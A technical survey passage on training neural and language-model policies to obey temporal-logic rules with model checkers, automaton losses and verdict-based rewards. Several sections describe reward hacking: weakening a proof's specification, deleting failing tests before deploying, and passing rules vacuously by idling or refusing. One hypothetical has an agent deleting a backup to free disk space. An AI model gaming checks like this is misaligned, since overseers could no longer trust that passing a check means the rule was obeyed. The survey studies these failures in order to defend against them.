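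Gall and colleagues compared exact and sampled gradients on 100 artificial chains, each with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. Within 100 seconds, gradient descent improved the reward far more with sampled gradients than with exact ones, because it could take many more steps. Sampling 10 or 100 runs per step gave the fastest early progress, but larger samples came closer to the best reward. On chains with about 260,000 states, one exact solver needed more than 200 seconds per gradient. The sampled gradient, from a million runs, differed from the exact one by about 1%.

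Their exact solvers follow Heck and colleagues' approach, in which the amount of computation increases with the number of parameters, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of sampling over a solver that uses the transposed system.

Sampling also works when a chain has infinitely many states, such as one for each position on a line. Gall and colleagues tested this on two continuous examples, with one and two parameters respectively, and gradient descent reached the known optimum in both.

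For a policy in an environment, each step's probability is π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). The factor P(s′ | s, a) doesn't depend on the network's weights, so its derivative is zero. Once the program records the actions, only ∂ log π(a | s) remains. The formula then becomes the ordinary reinforcement-learning estimate with a reward of 1 for acceptance, which doesn't need a model of the environment.

Like that estimate, it also gives a gradient of zero when no sampled run succeeds. The untrained release agent obeyed its rule in about 0.16% of 20-step runs, so this would happen in about 85% of batches of 100 runs. The exact method would still find the right direction because it includes every successful run, however improbable.

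### When the model is too large

Even simple systems can have many states. Volk and colleagues' tutorial models a children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Li and colleagues consider professors answering a meeting poll, each of whom is away, answering or done. Twelve professors give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Combining the system with a rule's automaton can multiply these numbers again.

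Tessa, a program by Li and colleagues, handles larger models by translating them into array calculations for a graphics processor, without storing the full transition matrix. On the hardest problems that any other tool could solve, it was over 100 times faster than the next best tool, using an older consumer graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. This advantage applies to models in which each state can lead to many others. Storm generally needs less memory when each state can lead to only a few others.

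Tessa's calculations run in JAX, a library that can differentiate them automatically and that researchers also use to train neural networks. Connecting a neural policy should therefore be fairly easy, but the paper's only gradient experiment adjusted the biases of two coins so that repeated flips would simulate a die. It found the right biases in a few seconds.

For networks that generate text or event sequences, each prefix may need its own state in the chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds such a chain by following the network's predictions, drops branches whose probability falls below a threshold, and bounds the resulting error. For example, if the retained traces that obey the rule have total probability .90 and the dropped branches have total probability .02, the true probability lies between .90 and .92. The method checks rules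 about the order of phases, among others, but doesn't train the network. If someone used it for training, the dropped branches would contribute nothing to the gradient.

### How far this has reached neural policies

Researchers have used model checkers on neural policies mostly to verify them after training. Gross and Spieker checked networks trained with PPO, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for language models that choose each action from the current state alone. The work on exact gradients has instead trained small controllers and tables of action probabilities, such as the drone's policy, which had 64 adjustable probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used a 50,000-state model of a pole balancing on a cart, but they only checked rules on it, which took up to about a minute per rule.

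*Unbiased Derivative Estimation for Stationary Mean of Parameterized Markov chains* (2026) comes closer, since it covers neural network policies and gets the derivatives of their action probabilities by backpropagation. However, it estimates gradients of long-run averages, such as the average length of a queue, not of the probability of obeying a rule. None of these papers trains a neural network with the exact gradient of a satisfaction probability.

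Training on this probability is mathematically possible, but each training step changes the action probabilities, so the program has to run the network on every reachable state again. For *Crazy Climber*, Gross and Spieker's program took 1,313 seconds to build and check a chain of 40,960 states. Almost all of this time went into building the chain, and a model of the same size without the neural policy took 0.4 seconds. At 1,313 seconds per step, 1,000 training steps would take about 15 days. A program designed for training could be much faster, because it could keep the list of transitions between steps and evaluate the network on many states at once.

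Checking only the policy's most probable action reduces the chain to 8,192 states but doesn't help with training, because the result, like a bare verdict, has no useful gradient. The same applies to the deterministic policies that Gross checks with Storm. Training needs the larger chain, which includes every action the policy might sample. If the deployed policy will always take its most probable action, the engineer has to check that version separately.

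## Training on a checker's verdicts and counterexamples

A model checker that returns no gradient can still help train a policy. A counterexample shows where the policy fails, so a program can generate more training data for those situations. The program can also use verdicts to rank several answers to the same question and train the policy to prefer the better ones. A verdict can also serve directly as a reward.

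### Retraining where the policy fails

In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) trained policies for agents that see only part of their surroundings, such as a robot that detects moving obstacles only at close range. Such an agent needs memory, so the policy is an LSTM, whose memory is a list of real numbers. These numbers can take too many values for a model checker to enumerate.

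Carr and colleagues therefore convert the network into a finite-state controller with a limited number of memory nodes. For each node and observation, the controller gives the probabilities of the actions and the next node. A small extra network compresses the LSTM's memory into a few numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1, so three numbers allow at most 27 nodes. They then run the network many times and record which node follows which.

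The controller and a model of the environment together form an induced Markov chain, and PRISM or Storm computes the probability of success from every state. If the policy fails the check, the program collects the critical states, where the probability of success is too low, along with the controller's memory node in each.

The cause could be that the network never learned what to do in these states, or that the conversion discarded memory the network relies on. To decide which, the program measures the entropy of the controller's choices there:

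H = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so the entropy H runs from 0 to 1. With four actions, equal probabilities give an H of 1, while probabilities of .97 for one action and .01 for each of the others give .12. A high average means the controller is choosing almost at random, presumably because the network saw too few similar situations, so the program generates more training data. If the average is low, the program adds memory instead.

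In a small example, an agent can't tell three starting states apart and must reach a target with probability at least .9. A controller with one memory node always goes up, which works from only one of the three states, so it succeeds a third of the time. The other two states are critical. The entropy there is zero, because the controller never hesitates, so the program adds a second node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement. (The overview in the 2020 conference version, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, gives the entropy rule the wrong way round, but its worked example applies it as described here.)

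The entropy test fails when a network is confidently wrong. The network's choices have low entropy, so the program adds memory, which doesn't help. The main harm is wasted time, because the program switches to retraining once the memory reaches a preset limit.

When the program does generate data, it starts new runs in the critical states. A teacher policy that sees the whole environment chooses the actions, after a small optimisation step shifts its action probabilities away from the critical states. The LSTM then learns to imitate these runs from the agent's limited observations, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The teacher can't demonstrate how to gather information, because it already sees everything.

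The table compares the extracted controllers with PRISM-POMDP, a tool that computes near-optimal policies without a neural network. It lists each method's probability of obeying the rule and its computing time.

| Task | States in the model | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles, 4 × 4 grid | 1,088 | .93 in 1,035 s | .92 in 160 s |
| The same, 5 × 5 grid | 2,725 | out of memory | .95 in 312 s |
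| The same, 30 × 30 grid | 4,045,840 | out of memory | .97 in 61,350 s |
| Repeated deliveries on slippery ground, 4 × 4 grid | 460 | .90 in 5 s | .80 in 180 s |

The method scales much further, but PRISM-POMDP was faster and better on the slippery task. Adding the rule's automaton to the model raised the extracted controller's score on that task from .80 to .85. On the 5 × 5 grid, model checking took only about 2 of the 312 seconds, while training the network took 206. These comparisons don't show whether starting from critical states works better than adding the same amount of ordinary data.

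Carr and colleagues point out that the verified probability applies to the extracted controller, not to the LSTM. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller.

### Counterexamples as things to avoid

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) includes counterexamples in the training objective. In apprenticeship learning, a program infers a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, then finds a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. If the demonstrations never enter an unsafe state, they give the program no information about danger. In the paper's 8 × 8 grid world, the expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations happened to avoid it. The policy learned from these demonstrations had an 82.6% chance of entering the area.

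Zhou and Li check every new policy with PRISM. If it is too dangerous, another program returns a counterexample: a set of rule-breaking runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for a reward that favours the expert over the policies found so far, and the safe policies over the counterexamples:

maximise over ω the smallest value of ω · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex)]

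Each μ lists the average features of the places a set of runs tends to visit. μ_E belongs to the expert, μ_π and μ_π′ to safe policies, and μ_cex to a counterexample. The vector ω defines the inferred reward, and 1 − k serves as a logic weight. The program lowers k each time a policy fails the check and resets k to 1 after finding a safe policy. It must start with a safe policy, which can be as useless as standing still, and it returns only policies that have passed the check.

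In one test, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. A run was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20° while the cart was far from the centre.

| Policy | Computed chance of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. On another task, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, a limit of 20% produced a policy that never reached the top in time.

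Zhou and Li built the models for both tasks from sampled data, so the accuracy of the computed probabilities depends on those samples. The method also predates most work on neural policies of this kind. Its reward is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and it finds each policy with standard planning algorithms instead of training a network.

### Counterexamples as places to practise

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) start without a model. As the agent explores, the program groups the visited states into safe and unsafe boxes and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one box to another. This reduced a grid with 3,200 states to 30 boxes. If the agent breaks the rule too often, exploration stops and a solver searches the box model for counterexamples, which are small parts of the model where the agent is likely to reach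 an unsafe state.

Each counterexample becomes a simulated environment in which the agent practises. The program replays recorded steps that match the counterexample and penalises the agent for reaching an unsafe state. When the agent returns to the real environment, it can still take any action, but it is less likely to choose dangerous ones. It therefore makes many of its repeat mistakes in simulation.

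The table shows the share of safe episodes during exploration. The baseline is Q-learning for the first two environments and DQN, its neural version, for the others.

| Environment | Baseline | With practice on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | .299 | .572 |
| Slippery frozen lake | .339 | .443 |
| Grid with continuous positions | .548 | .687 |
| Mars rover | .681 | .775 |

The share of safe episodes rose by an average of 40.3% in relative terms, and the first grid contributes more than half of that figure. Safety violations fell by about 29% on average, but the abstract gives 40.3% as the average reduction in violations. Ji and Filieri describe the rewards as comparable, although the rover's fell from .947 to .86.

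The agent has to enter an unsafe area at least once before the model can include that area, so the method suits tasks where a first mistake is acceptable and would not protect the release agent's only backup.

### Ranking answers by the rules they satisfy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write driving instructions. They used a model checker instead of people, who usually do this work, to compare its answers.

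1. The language model writes numbered steps for a task such as "turn right at the traffic light". They sample several answers for each task.
2. The language model rewrites each answer in a fixed vocabulary, with conditions such as "car from left" and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser turns the steps into a finite controller with one state per step.
4. The model checker NuSMV combines the controller with a model of the road and checks it against each of 15 traffic rules.
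5. For every two answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer.

About 3,000 of these pairs went into *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log π(A)/π₀(A) − log π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π(A) is the probability that the language model now gives to A, π₀(A) is the probability before fine-tuning, σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive constant. Lowering the loss makes A more probable relative to B. The gradient passes only through the language model's probabilities, and the checker just determines which answer is A.

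Before training, the steps in one answer were to watch for a green light, check for cars from the left, check for pedestrians, and then turn right. NuSMV found a sequence of events in which these steps fail. While the car is checking for pedestrians, the light turns red and another car arrives from the left, but there is no step for looking again. Yang and colleagues argue that a human reviewer would probably miss this case. After training, the instructions had the car check for cars and pedestrians together, just before the turn, and satisfied every rule.

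The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%, and also rose on tasks outside the training data. When Yang and colleagues ran the controllers in the driving simulator Carla, the cars obeyed each of the five tested rules more often than before. The simulator is a useful second check because it is more detailed than the hand-built road model.

The ranking discards much of the checker's output. It counts every rule equally, so an answer that breaks one rule by endangering a pedestrian ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. Two answers with the same count give no preference. DPO also never receives the counterexample, so the training signal doesn't identify which step caused the problem.

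Another weakness is that a car can satisfy many traffic rules by not moving. A controller that always stops would satisfy all five rules tested in Carla. The rule book therefore has to include rules that require progress, or the ranking will favour instructions that leave the car at the junction.

### Using a verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use a verdict directly. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces the run y, and let R(y) be 1 if y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The gradient of the acceptance probability is then

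∇ Σ_y π(y) R(y) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

The first step works because R(y) doesn't depend on the weights. A given run passes or fails regardless of how likely the policy was to produce it. The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. The result is the average that reinforcement learning already estimates from sampled runs, with the verdict as the return.

This fits a trace checker, but a model checker checks the whole policy at once, so there is no single run to reward. The formula still works if a larger network generates the policies, as in the driving example, where each set of instructions is a complete controller. The "run" y is then the text of the instructions, and the verdict covers everything that could happen on the modelled road, but not other instructions the language model might generate next time.

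Recent work on language models mostly uses a variant called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each task, the program samples a group of runs and compares each reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the standard deviation. If two runs out of eight pass, the average is .25 and the standard deviation is about .43. The two passing runs each score about +1.7 and the other six about −.6, so training makes the passing runs more probable and the others less probable.

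If every run in a group gets the same verdict, all the scores are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. This happens often when success is very rare or very common:

| Chance that a run passes | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
|---|---|
| .001 | 1.6% |
| .01 | 15% |
| .1 | 81% |
| .5 | almost 100% |
| .99 | 15% |
| .999 | 1.6% |

The untrained release agent obeys its rule in about 0.16% of 20-step runs, so only about one group in 40 would contain a success. The bottom row matters more for safety, because a policy that deletes the backup once in a thousand runs gets no correction from 98% of its groups, despite being far from safe.

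### Scoring partial compliance

A common remedy is to replace the verdict with a score for partial compliance. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, did this for language models that call software tools. Their system is a trace checker that reads a record of the tool calls. It splits the required procedure into many small constraints, each with a weight:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

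| Type of constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 |
| Order of two particular calls | 3 |
| Number of calls to a tool | 3 |
| Choice of the right branch | 2 |
| Arguments given in the task | 1.5 |
| Exact arguments, including computed values | 1 |

Suppose a task has one constraint of each type, for a total weight of 14.5. An agent that makes two calls in the wrong order breaks the first two constraints and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or .52. An agent that passes along a wrong number breaks only the last constraint and scores .93. Both agents would fail under a pass-or-fail verdict.

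The training reward combines this score with two others:

reward = .5 × compliance + .25 × answer + .25 × e^(−d)

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The number d is the edit distance between the agent's calls and a reference sequence. A missing, extra or wrong call adds 1 to d, and a correct call with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 300 short tasks with simple arithmetic tools. GRPO sampled 16 runs per task, and training took about 317 hours on one small machine.

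| Test tasks | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers (83 tasks) | .564 → .850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Patterns not in training (39 tasks) | .628 → .803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| New tool names (39 tasks) | .647 → .772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark, with longer procedures (360 tasks) | .562 → .775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The gains on new patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures, though the 46.2% score represents only 18 correct answers out of 39 tasks. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, which means that much of the improvement came from the model no longer calling tools in loops.

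It is unclear how much the compliance score contributed, because these results compare the model trained on the full reward only with the untrained model. The other two terms, especially the edit distance, could have produced some of the same gains, since Elkoussy and Perez generate both the constraints and the reference sequence from the same correct run. Isolating the effect of the temporal rules would require training a model with the other two terms alone.

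The model scored 0% on one task template, which combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward gives no gradient when a model can't produce even part of the right sequence. But this template wasn't in the training set, so the score shows that skills learned on simpler tasks didn't transfer, not whether the reward would give a gradient if the model trained on such tasks.

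An average compliance of .803 means that the average run satisfied constraints carrying about 80% of the weight. It isn't the share of runs that followed the whole procedure, which could be zero. Partial credit is risky for a rule that must never be broken. If "never delete the backup" were one of seven equally weighted constraints, a run that deleted the backup could still score .86.

Without any training, the same constraints can also block a forbidden tool call before it happens. In a test of seven larger models, blocking the call and issuing a warning raised compliance for five, in one case from .596 to .867, but slightly lowered it for the other two, which were strong models. Blocking can't enforce rules that require something to happen eventually.

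### Does a graded score train better than a verdict?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, compared the two directly. Their policies are language models that write programs with proofs of correctness, and a program verifier decides whether the code meets its specification for every possible input. The specifications aren't temporal rules, but the verdict has the same weakness because almost every early attempt fails.

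The verifier breaks the problem into proof obligations, such as "this index is never out of range" or "the result is correct on exit". Ma and colleagues reward the weighted share of obligations that the program proves. They fix the list in advance because a policy could otherwise raise its share by giving itself easier obligations. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, for a score between 2 and 3, while a partial proof obtained without cheating can't score more than 1. AgentLTL's reward has no such gap. In the example with six constraints, fixing the last wrong argument would add only 0.03 through the compliance term.

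On held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with proofs, the results were:

| Training | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% |

The last two rows used otherwise identical settings, so the 22.5-percentage-point difference is good evidence that the extra detail helps. Temporal rules don't always split up so easily, since a conjunction such as the release rule has three natural parts but "never delete the backup" has only one. The automaton's progress towards acceptance can supply intermediate rewards for rules that require reaching something, but not for a rule that a single step can break.

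*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used a less informative reward to train a language model to translate written requirements into temporal formulas. The reward depends on whether the formula is well formed, whether some trace satisfies it and another breaks it, and how much repair it needed. With this training, 27.8% of the formulas were equivalent to the correct ones, compared with 18.2% without it. The 18.2% baseline had no reinforcement learning at all, so part of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the checks.

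### Passing the check without obeying the rule

The reward in *NeuroNL2LTL* does not compare the formula with the requirement. A model that output "p eventually happens" for every requirement would pass every check and earn the full reward. The trained model didn't do this, perhaps because it had already learned from about 180,000 correct translations, but only 28% of its formulas were right, although 86% passed the checks.

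Policies can exploit a gap like this whenever passing the check is easier than doing what the engineer wanted. Ma and colleagues describe several ways to cheat a program verifier. A policy can weaken the specification until it is trivially true, restrict the allowed inputs to exclude the difficult ones, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The verifier then correctly certifies a program that doesn't do what the engineer intended.

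Their defence is an audit that overrides the verifier's verdict. It compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the proof for unproved assumptions. The penalties are large enough to make cheating worse than an honest attempt:

| What the policy submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
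| Nothing | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

By Ma and colleagues' numbers, altering the specification scores higher than submitting nothing, although they write that submitting nothing scores higher than any dishonest attempt. This discrepancy shouldn't matter much, because an honest attempt that proves nothing still gets 0.

A release agent could cheat similarly. If the symbol t (tests passed) comes from a test program that the agent can edit, the agent can delete the failing tests and then deploy. The trace still satisfies "no deployment before the tests pass", and a trace checker can't detect the deletion because it reads only the symbols. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the tests and the labelling code, or an audit must compare them with the originals.

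Some rules can be satisfied by doing nothing, like the car that never moves. Elkoussy and Perez checked language models' answers to questions about software repositories against a rule that every name, file path and number must appear in something the model had looked up. An answer that contains none of these passes automatically. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. They changed the prompt rather than training the models, but a reward based on the same rule would also favour refusing.

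A model checker catches the rare violations that checks of single runs miss, but a policy can still pass by exploiting errors in the model. If the road model in the driving example left out cyclists, instructions that didn't mention cyclists would rank as highly as instructions to watch for them. A shorter answer might even rank higher because it would have fewer steps that could break the other rules.

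## The two kinds of loss compared on one task

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains the same policy with both an automaton loss and a model-checker loss, although one may exist elsewhere. Published comparisons tend to be between methods of the same kind. For example, *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* compares differentiable automaton rewards with discrete ones. Gall and colleagues came closest when they followed exact and sampled gradients on the same Markov chains, but the chains contained no neural policy.

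The two kinds of loss can instead be compared on the release agent with unreliable tests. The agent runs the tests with probability p and otherwise deploys untested code, and the tests pass with probability .9. Both losses target the acceptance probability here, but the requirements for obtaining it differ.

| | Automaton loss | Model-checker loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | the rule and a way to label each step | the rule, the labels, and every state and transition probability of the environment |
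| Output | an estimate of the acceptance probability from a set of traces | the acceptance probability in the model, up to a small numerical error |
| Source of the gradient | backpropagation through a soft automaton, or rewards | the equations of the induced Markov chain |
| Cost per update | running the policy for N traces | running the policy in every reachable state, then solving two linear systems |
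| Rules covered | LTLf rules and, with Büchi automata, rules for endless runs | the same, plus limits on the probability itself, such as "at least .99" |
| Guarantee | none from the loss; fresh traces can bound the violation rate | holds for this policy in this model |

A model checker that feeds back verdicts or counterexamples needs the same knowledge but supplies no gradient.

In practice, the choice often depends on how much is known about the environment's states and transitions. An engineer can write the whole model of this small release agent in a few lines. Nobody can list the states of a live server on which an agent types arbitrary commands, so the realistic options there are an automaton loss or a heavily simplified model. In a board game, the rules already specify every transition, and estimating the probability from samples would waste that information.

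An automaton loss still depends partly on the environment. The symbol t (tests passed) depends on the outcome of the tests, so the agent's probability of choosing to test is not the probability of t. That outcome has to come from the real test suite, a simulator or a network that predicts it.

### Sampling error and model error

At p = .5, the equations give an acceptance probability of .474. Running the automaton on 100 sampled traces estimates the same value with a standard error of about .05. Suppose the model is wrong and the tests really pass only 60% of the time.

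| | Tests really pass with probability .9 | Tests really pass with probability .6 |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance probability | .474 | .375 |
| Model checker, assuming .9 | .474 | .474 |
| 100 traces from the real system | about .474 ± .05 | about .375 ± .05 |

Sampling error has a known size and shrinks as the number of traces grows, to about .005 for 10,000 traces. More computation doesn't reduce model error, and you can't detect it from the checker's output.

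The wrong model does less harm during training than in the final check. The derivative of the acceptance probability with respect to p is .997 in the model and .94 in reality, so gradient descent raises p in either case. But if the engineer requires an acceptance probability of at least .75, a policy that tests with probability .77 passes the check even though it obeys the rule in only two out of three real runs.

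Traces protect against this error only if they come from the real system. Mezini and colleagues' global loss is computed on traces that the network generates, and the Trajectory Transformer in the ColourBomb experiments predicts its own positions. Such losses include both sampling error and the network's errors about the environment.

On the other hand, a good model makes much better use of limited data. Suppose an engineer runs the tests once on each of 100 releases, and 90 pass. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is roughly .84 to .96, which puts the acceptance probability between .457 and .490. Estimating the acceptance probability from 100 complete runs of the agent instead would give an interval of about .38 to .57. The model gives a narrower interval because it already contains the agent's exact action probabilities and the fact that a failed test leads back to the same choice.

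That advantage disappears if the structure is wrong. For example, 10% of releases might contain a bug that makes the tests fail every time, while the other 90% always pass. The pass rate over 100 different releases is still about .9, but rerunning the tests on a broken release never makes them pass. The true acceptance probability is .9 × .5 = .45, which lies outside the narrow interval.

Some tools accept a range for a transition probability instead of a single number. Volk and colleagues describe Storm's support for these interval models. If the pass rate lies between .6 and .9, the acceptance probability at p = .5 lies between .375 and .474, so an engineer can rely on the lower figure. Intervals only cover uncertainty about the numbers, so they would not have revealed the permanently broken releases.

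### Wrong symbols and unseen traces

The corresponding weakness of an automaton loss is that its symbols can be wrong. Suppose the labelling program reports "tests passed" after one in five failed tests, and the agent deploys whenever it gets that report. At p = .5, the automaton accepts 47.9% of traces, but only 46.9% of runs obey the rule. The gap widens as training succeeds. An agent that always tests has a measured acceptance probability of 1, yet it still deploys a release that failed its tests in about one run out of 46. More traces wouldn't help, because the automaton would accept all of them.

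Model checking also needs labels, so it can share this error. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the user writes labelling rules and a program applies them to every state of a hospital model. This avoids annotating hundreds of states by hand, but a mistake in a rule would affect every state it covers. The labels for training and for the final check are less likely to contain the same mistake if they are written separately, ideally by different people.

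An engineer also can't learn from traces about situations that they don't contain. Suppose the server's disk fills up in one run out of 5,000, and the agent then deletes the backup to make room. A set of 1,000 traces has an 82% chance of containing no run with a full disk. If the engineer thinks of this event, they can include it in a model even if nobody has seen it happen, and the checker will then count it however rare it is.

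### What a good result proves

A low logic loss does not rule out rare violations. Even if the estimate is perfect, a loss of 0.001 on the scale −ln P corresponds to about one violation in a thousand runs, and most small batches of traces would contain none.

Average scores can overstate or understate how well a network meets a requirement, as Gross found with networks for a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. The network that agreed with the optimal actions 98.4% of the time satisfied this requirement with probability 0. For the simpler requirement of completing both jobs, two other networks chose optimally in only 39% of the states and still succeeded with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result, while the 98.4% network made a mistake in a state it could not avoid reaching.

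Traces can support a stronger claim if the engineer collects new ones after training. Suppose a policy breaks the rule in a share r of its runs. The chance that 3,000 independent runs contain no violation is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.1%. So if 3,000 traces contain no violation, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n traces without a violation give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes three million traces. One violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

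The calculation requires several conditions that are easy to break:

- The traces have to be independent. If a policy always takes its most probable action in an environment without chance, 3,000 runs from the same start are one run repeated 3,000 times.
- The policy and the environment have to match those in deployment. Further training invalidates the bound.
- The traces can't also have served to choose the policy. Suppose 20 checkpoints (versions saved during training) each break the rule in .1% of runs, and the engineer tests every one on 3,000 traces. The chance that at least one comes through without a violation is 64%.

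Even a valid bound of 0.1% may be too weak. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 releases in a year has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once that year.

Model checking avoids the problem with checkpoints because luck doesn't affect a computed probability. Its guarantee is also far stronger than a statistical bound, but it covers only the policy, rule and model that were checked. Gross checked six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 on a version of the model with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two networks did so with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this, because a two-job episode ends before the taxi has to act with two jobs already done.

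### Obeying a rule by doing nothing

Verification researchers call a rule *vacuously* satisfied when it holds for an uninteresting reason, for example when a car obeys traffic rules only because it never moves.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* appears to contain an example. Several small language models had to cross a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where the agent often slips sideways. Storm computed the probability of falling into the water, which was at least .96 for four of the models, .18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning, and 0 for Mistral 7B.

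Mistral's policy, however, could reach only four cells, and the shortest path to the goal covers seven. Storm found four states and ten transitions, exactly the counts for an agent that always chooses "up". Such an agent keeps pushing against the top edge and slides back and forth along the first row forever. Gross reports that no policy can reach the goal on this lake with a probability above .822, so even the best policy falls into a hole about 18% of the time and would rank below Mistral's on safety alone.

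Both kinds of loss can train a policy to behave this way. Suppose the release agent can also end the run without deploying. It currently tests with probability .5, deploys untested code with probability .4 and ends the run with probability .1. The table gives the probability of obeying the rule after each choice.

| Choice | "Never deploy before the tests pass" | The same, and "eventually deploy" |
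|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | .958 | .947 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Deploy untested code | 0 | 0 |

With the safety rule alone, doing nothing is slightly better than testing, because a failed test returns the agent to a choice where it might still deploy. A model checker computes these numbers exactly and an automaton loss estimates them from traces, so both favour the idle agent. Adding the "eventually" clause makes doing nothing worthless under both. The problem comes from the rule, so switching to the other kind of loss does not fix it.

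The clause has to name the actual job. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return to its charging station periodically. This rule requires something to keep happening, but the robot can satisfy it by staying at the charger permanently. The taxi requirement has the form "no passenger on low fuel until both jobs are done", so the taxi can't satisfy it by never picking anyone up.

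An "eventually" clause also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In the preprint version of the ColourBomb experiments by Ansarifard and colleagues, the Decision Transformer with a logic weight of .6 avoided every bomb but never reached a goal, whether the rule was only "avoid bombs" or also required reaching a goal. The policy scored perfectly under the first rule and zero under the second, so the extra clause showed the failure in the score but didn't prevent it. At a weight of .8, the policy reached a goal every time under either rule, which suggests that the clause wasn't the reason it succeeded.

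The task loss offers another remedy. If the recorded traces contain tests and deployments, a policy that gives each of those symbols a probability of .01 incurs a cross-entropy loss of 4.6 every time one occurs. The task loss has less influence as the logic weight w approaches 1. With a model-checker loss, the expected reward can do the same job, as it did for Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone. Neither remedy works if the task doesn't reward activity.

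An engineer can detect an idle policy by measuring the probability of finishing the job as well as the probability of obeying the rule. A model checker can compute both from the same Markov chain, and a trace checker can estimate both from the same traces.

### Training with an automaton and checking with a model

An engineer can also combine the two methods by training with an automaton loss, which needs no model, and then running a model checker on the finished policy or on each checkpoint, rather than after every update. One check of Gross and Spieker's *Crazy Climber* policy takes about 22 minutes, so checking after each of 1,000 training steps would take about 15 days. If the policy fails the check, the critical states or counterexamples can guide further training, as in the work of Carr and colleagues.

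The engineer can prepare for the check by designing a policy that observes only the environment's state and the DFA's state. The Markov chain then doesn't need a separate state for every possible past, as it may with a sequence model. Pairing 10,000 environment states with the release agent's four DFA states gives at most 40,000 states, about the size of the *Crazy Climber* chain.

### What current tools can verify

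Gross and Spieker's program treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only how long it takes to compute the network's output in each state.

For language models, that time can be very long. In the experiments that included the frozen lake, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters needed about a second per state on a stock-market task with 691 states. DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters took over four hours to cover the 17 states of the lake, or about 15 minutes per state, probably because it writes out long reasoning before each answer. On the stock-market task, it reached the five-hour time limit. A model with 40,960 states would take about 11 hours at Llama's speed and more than a year at DeepSeek-R1's. These were small language models on a single machine. Faster hardware that handles many states at once would cut the times considerably, but the number of queries would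 still grow with the number of states.

Continuous quantities such as speed and angle give infinitely many states. *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) handles this by dividing the state space into small boxes. For each box, the program samples five states and runs the network on them. If the network outputs the same action for at least four, the program assigns that action to the whole box. Otherwise, it samples again. If actions are continuous, it assigns the average. The result is a finite policy that an ordinary model checker can handle.

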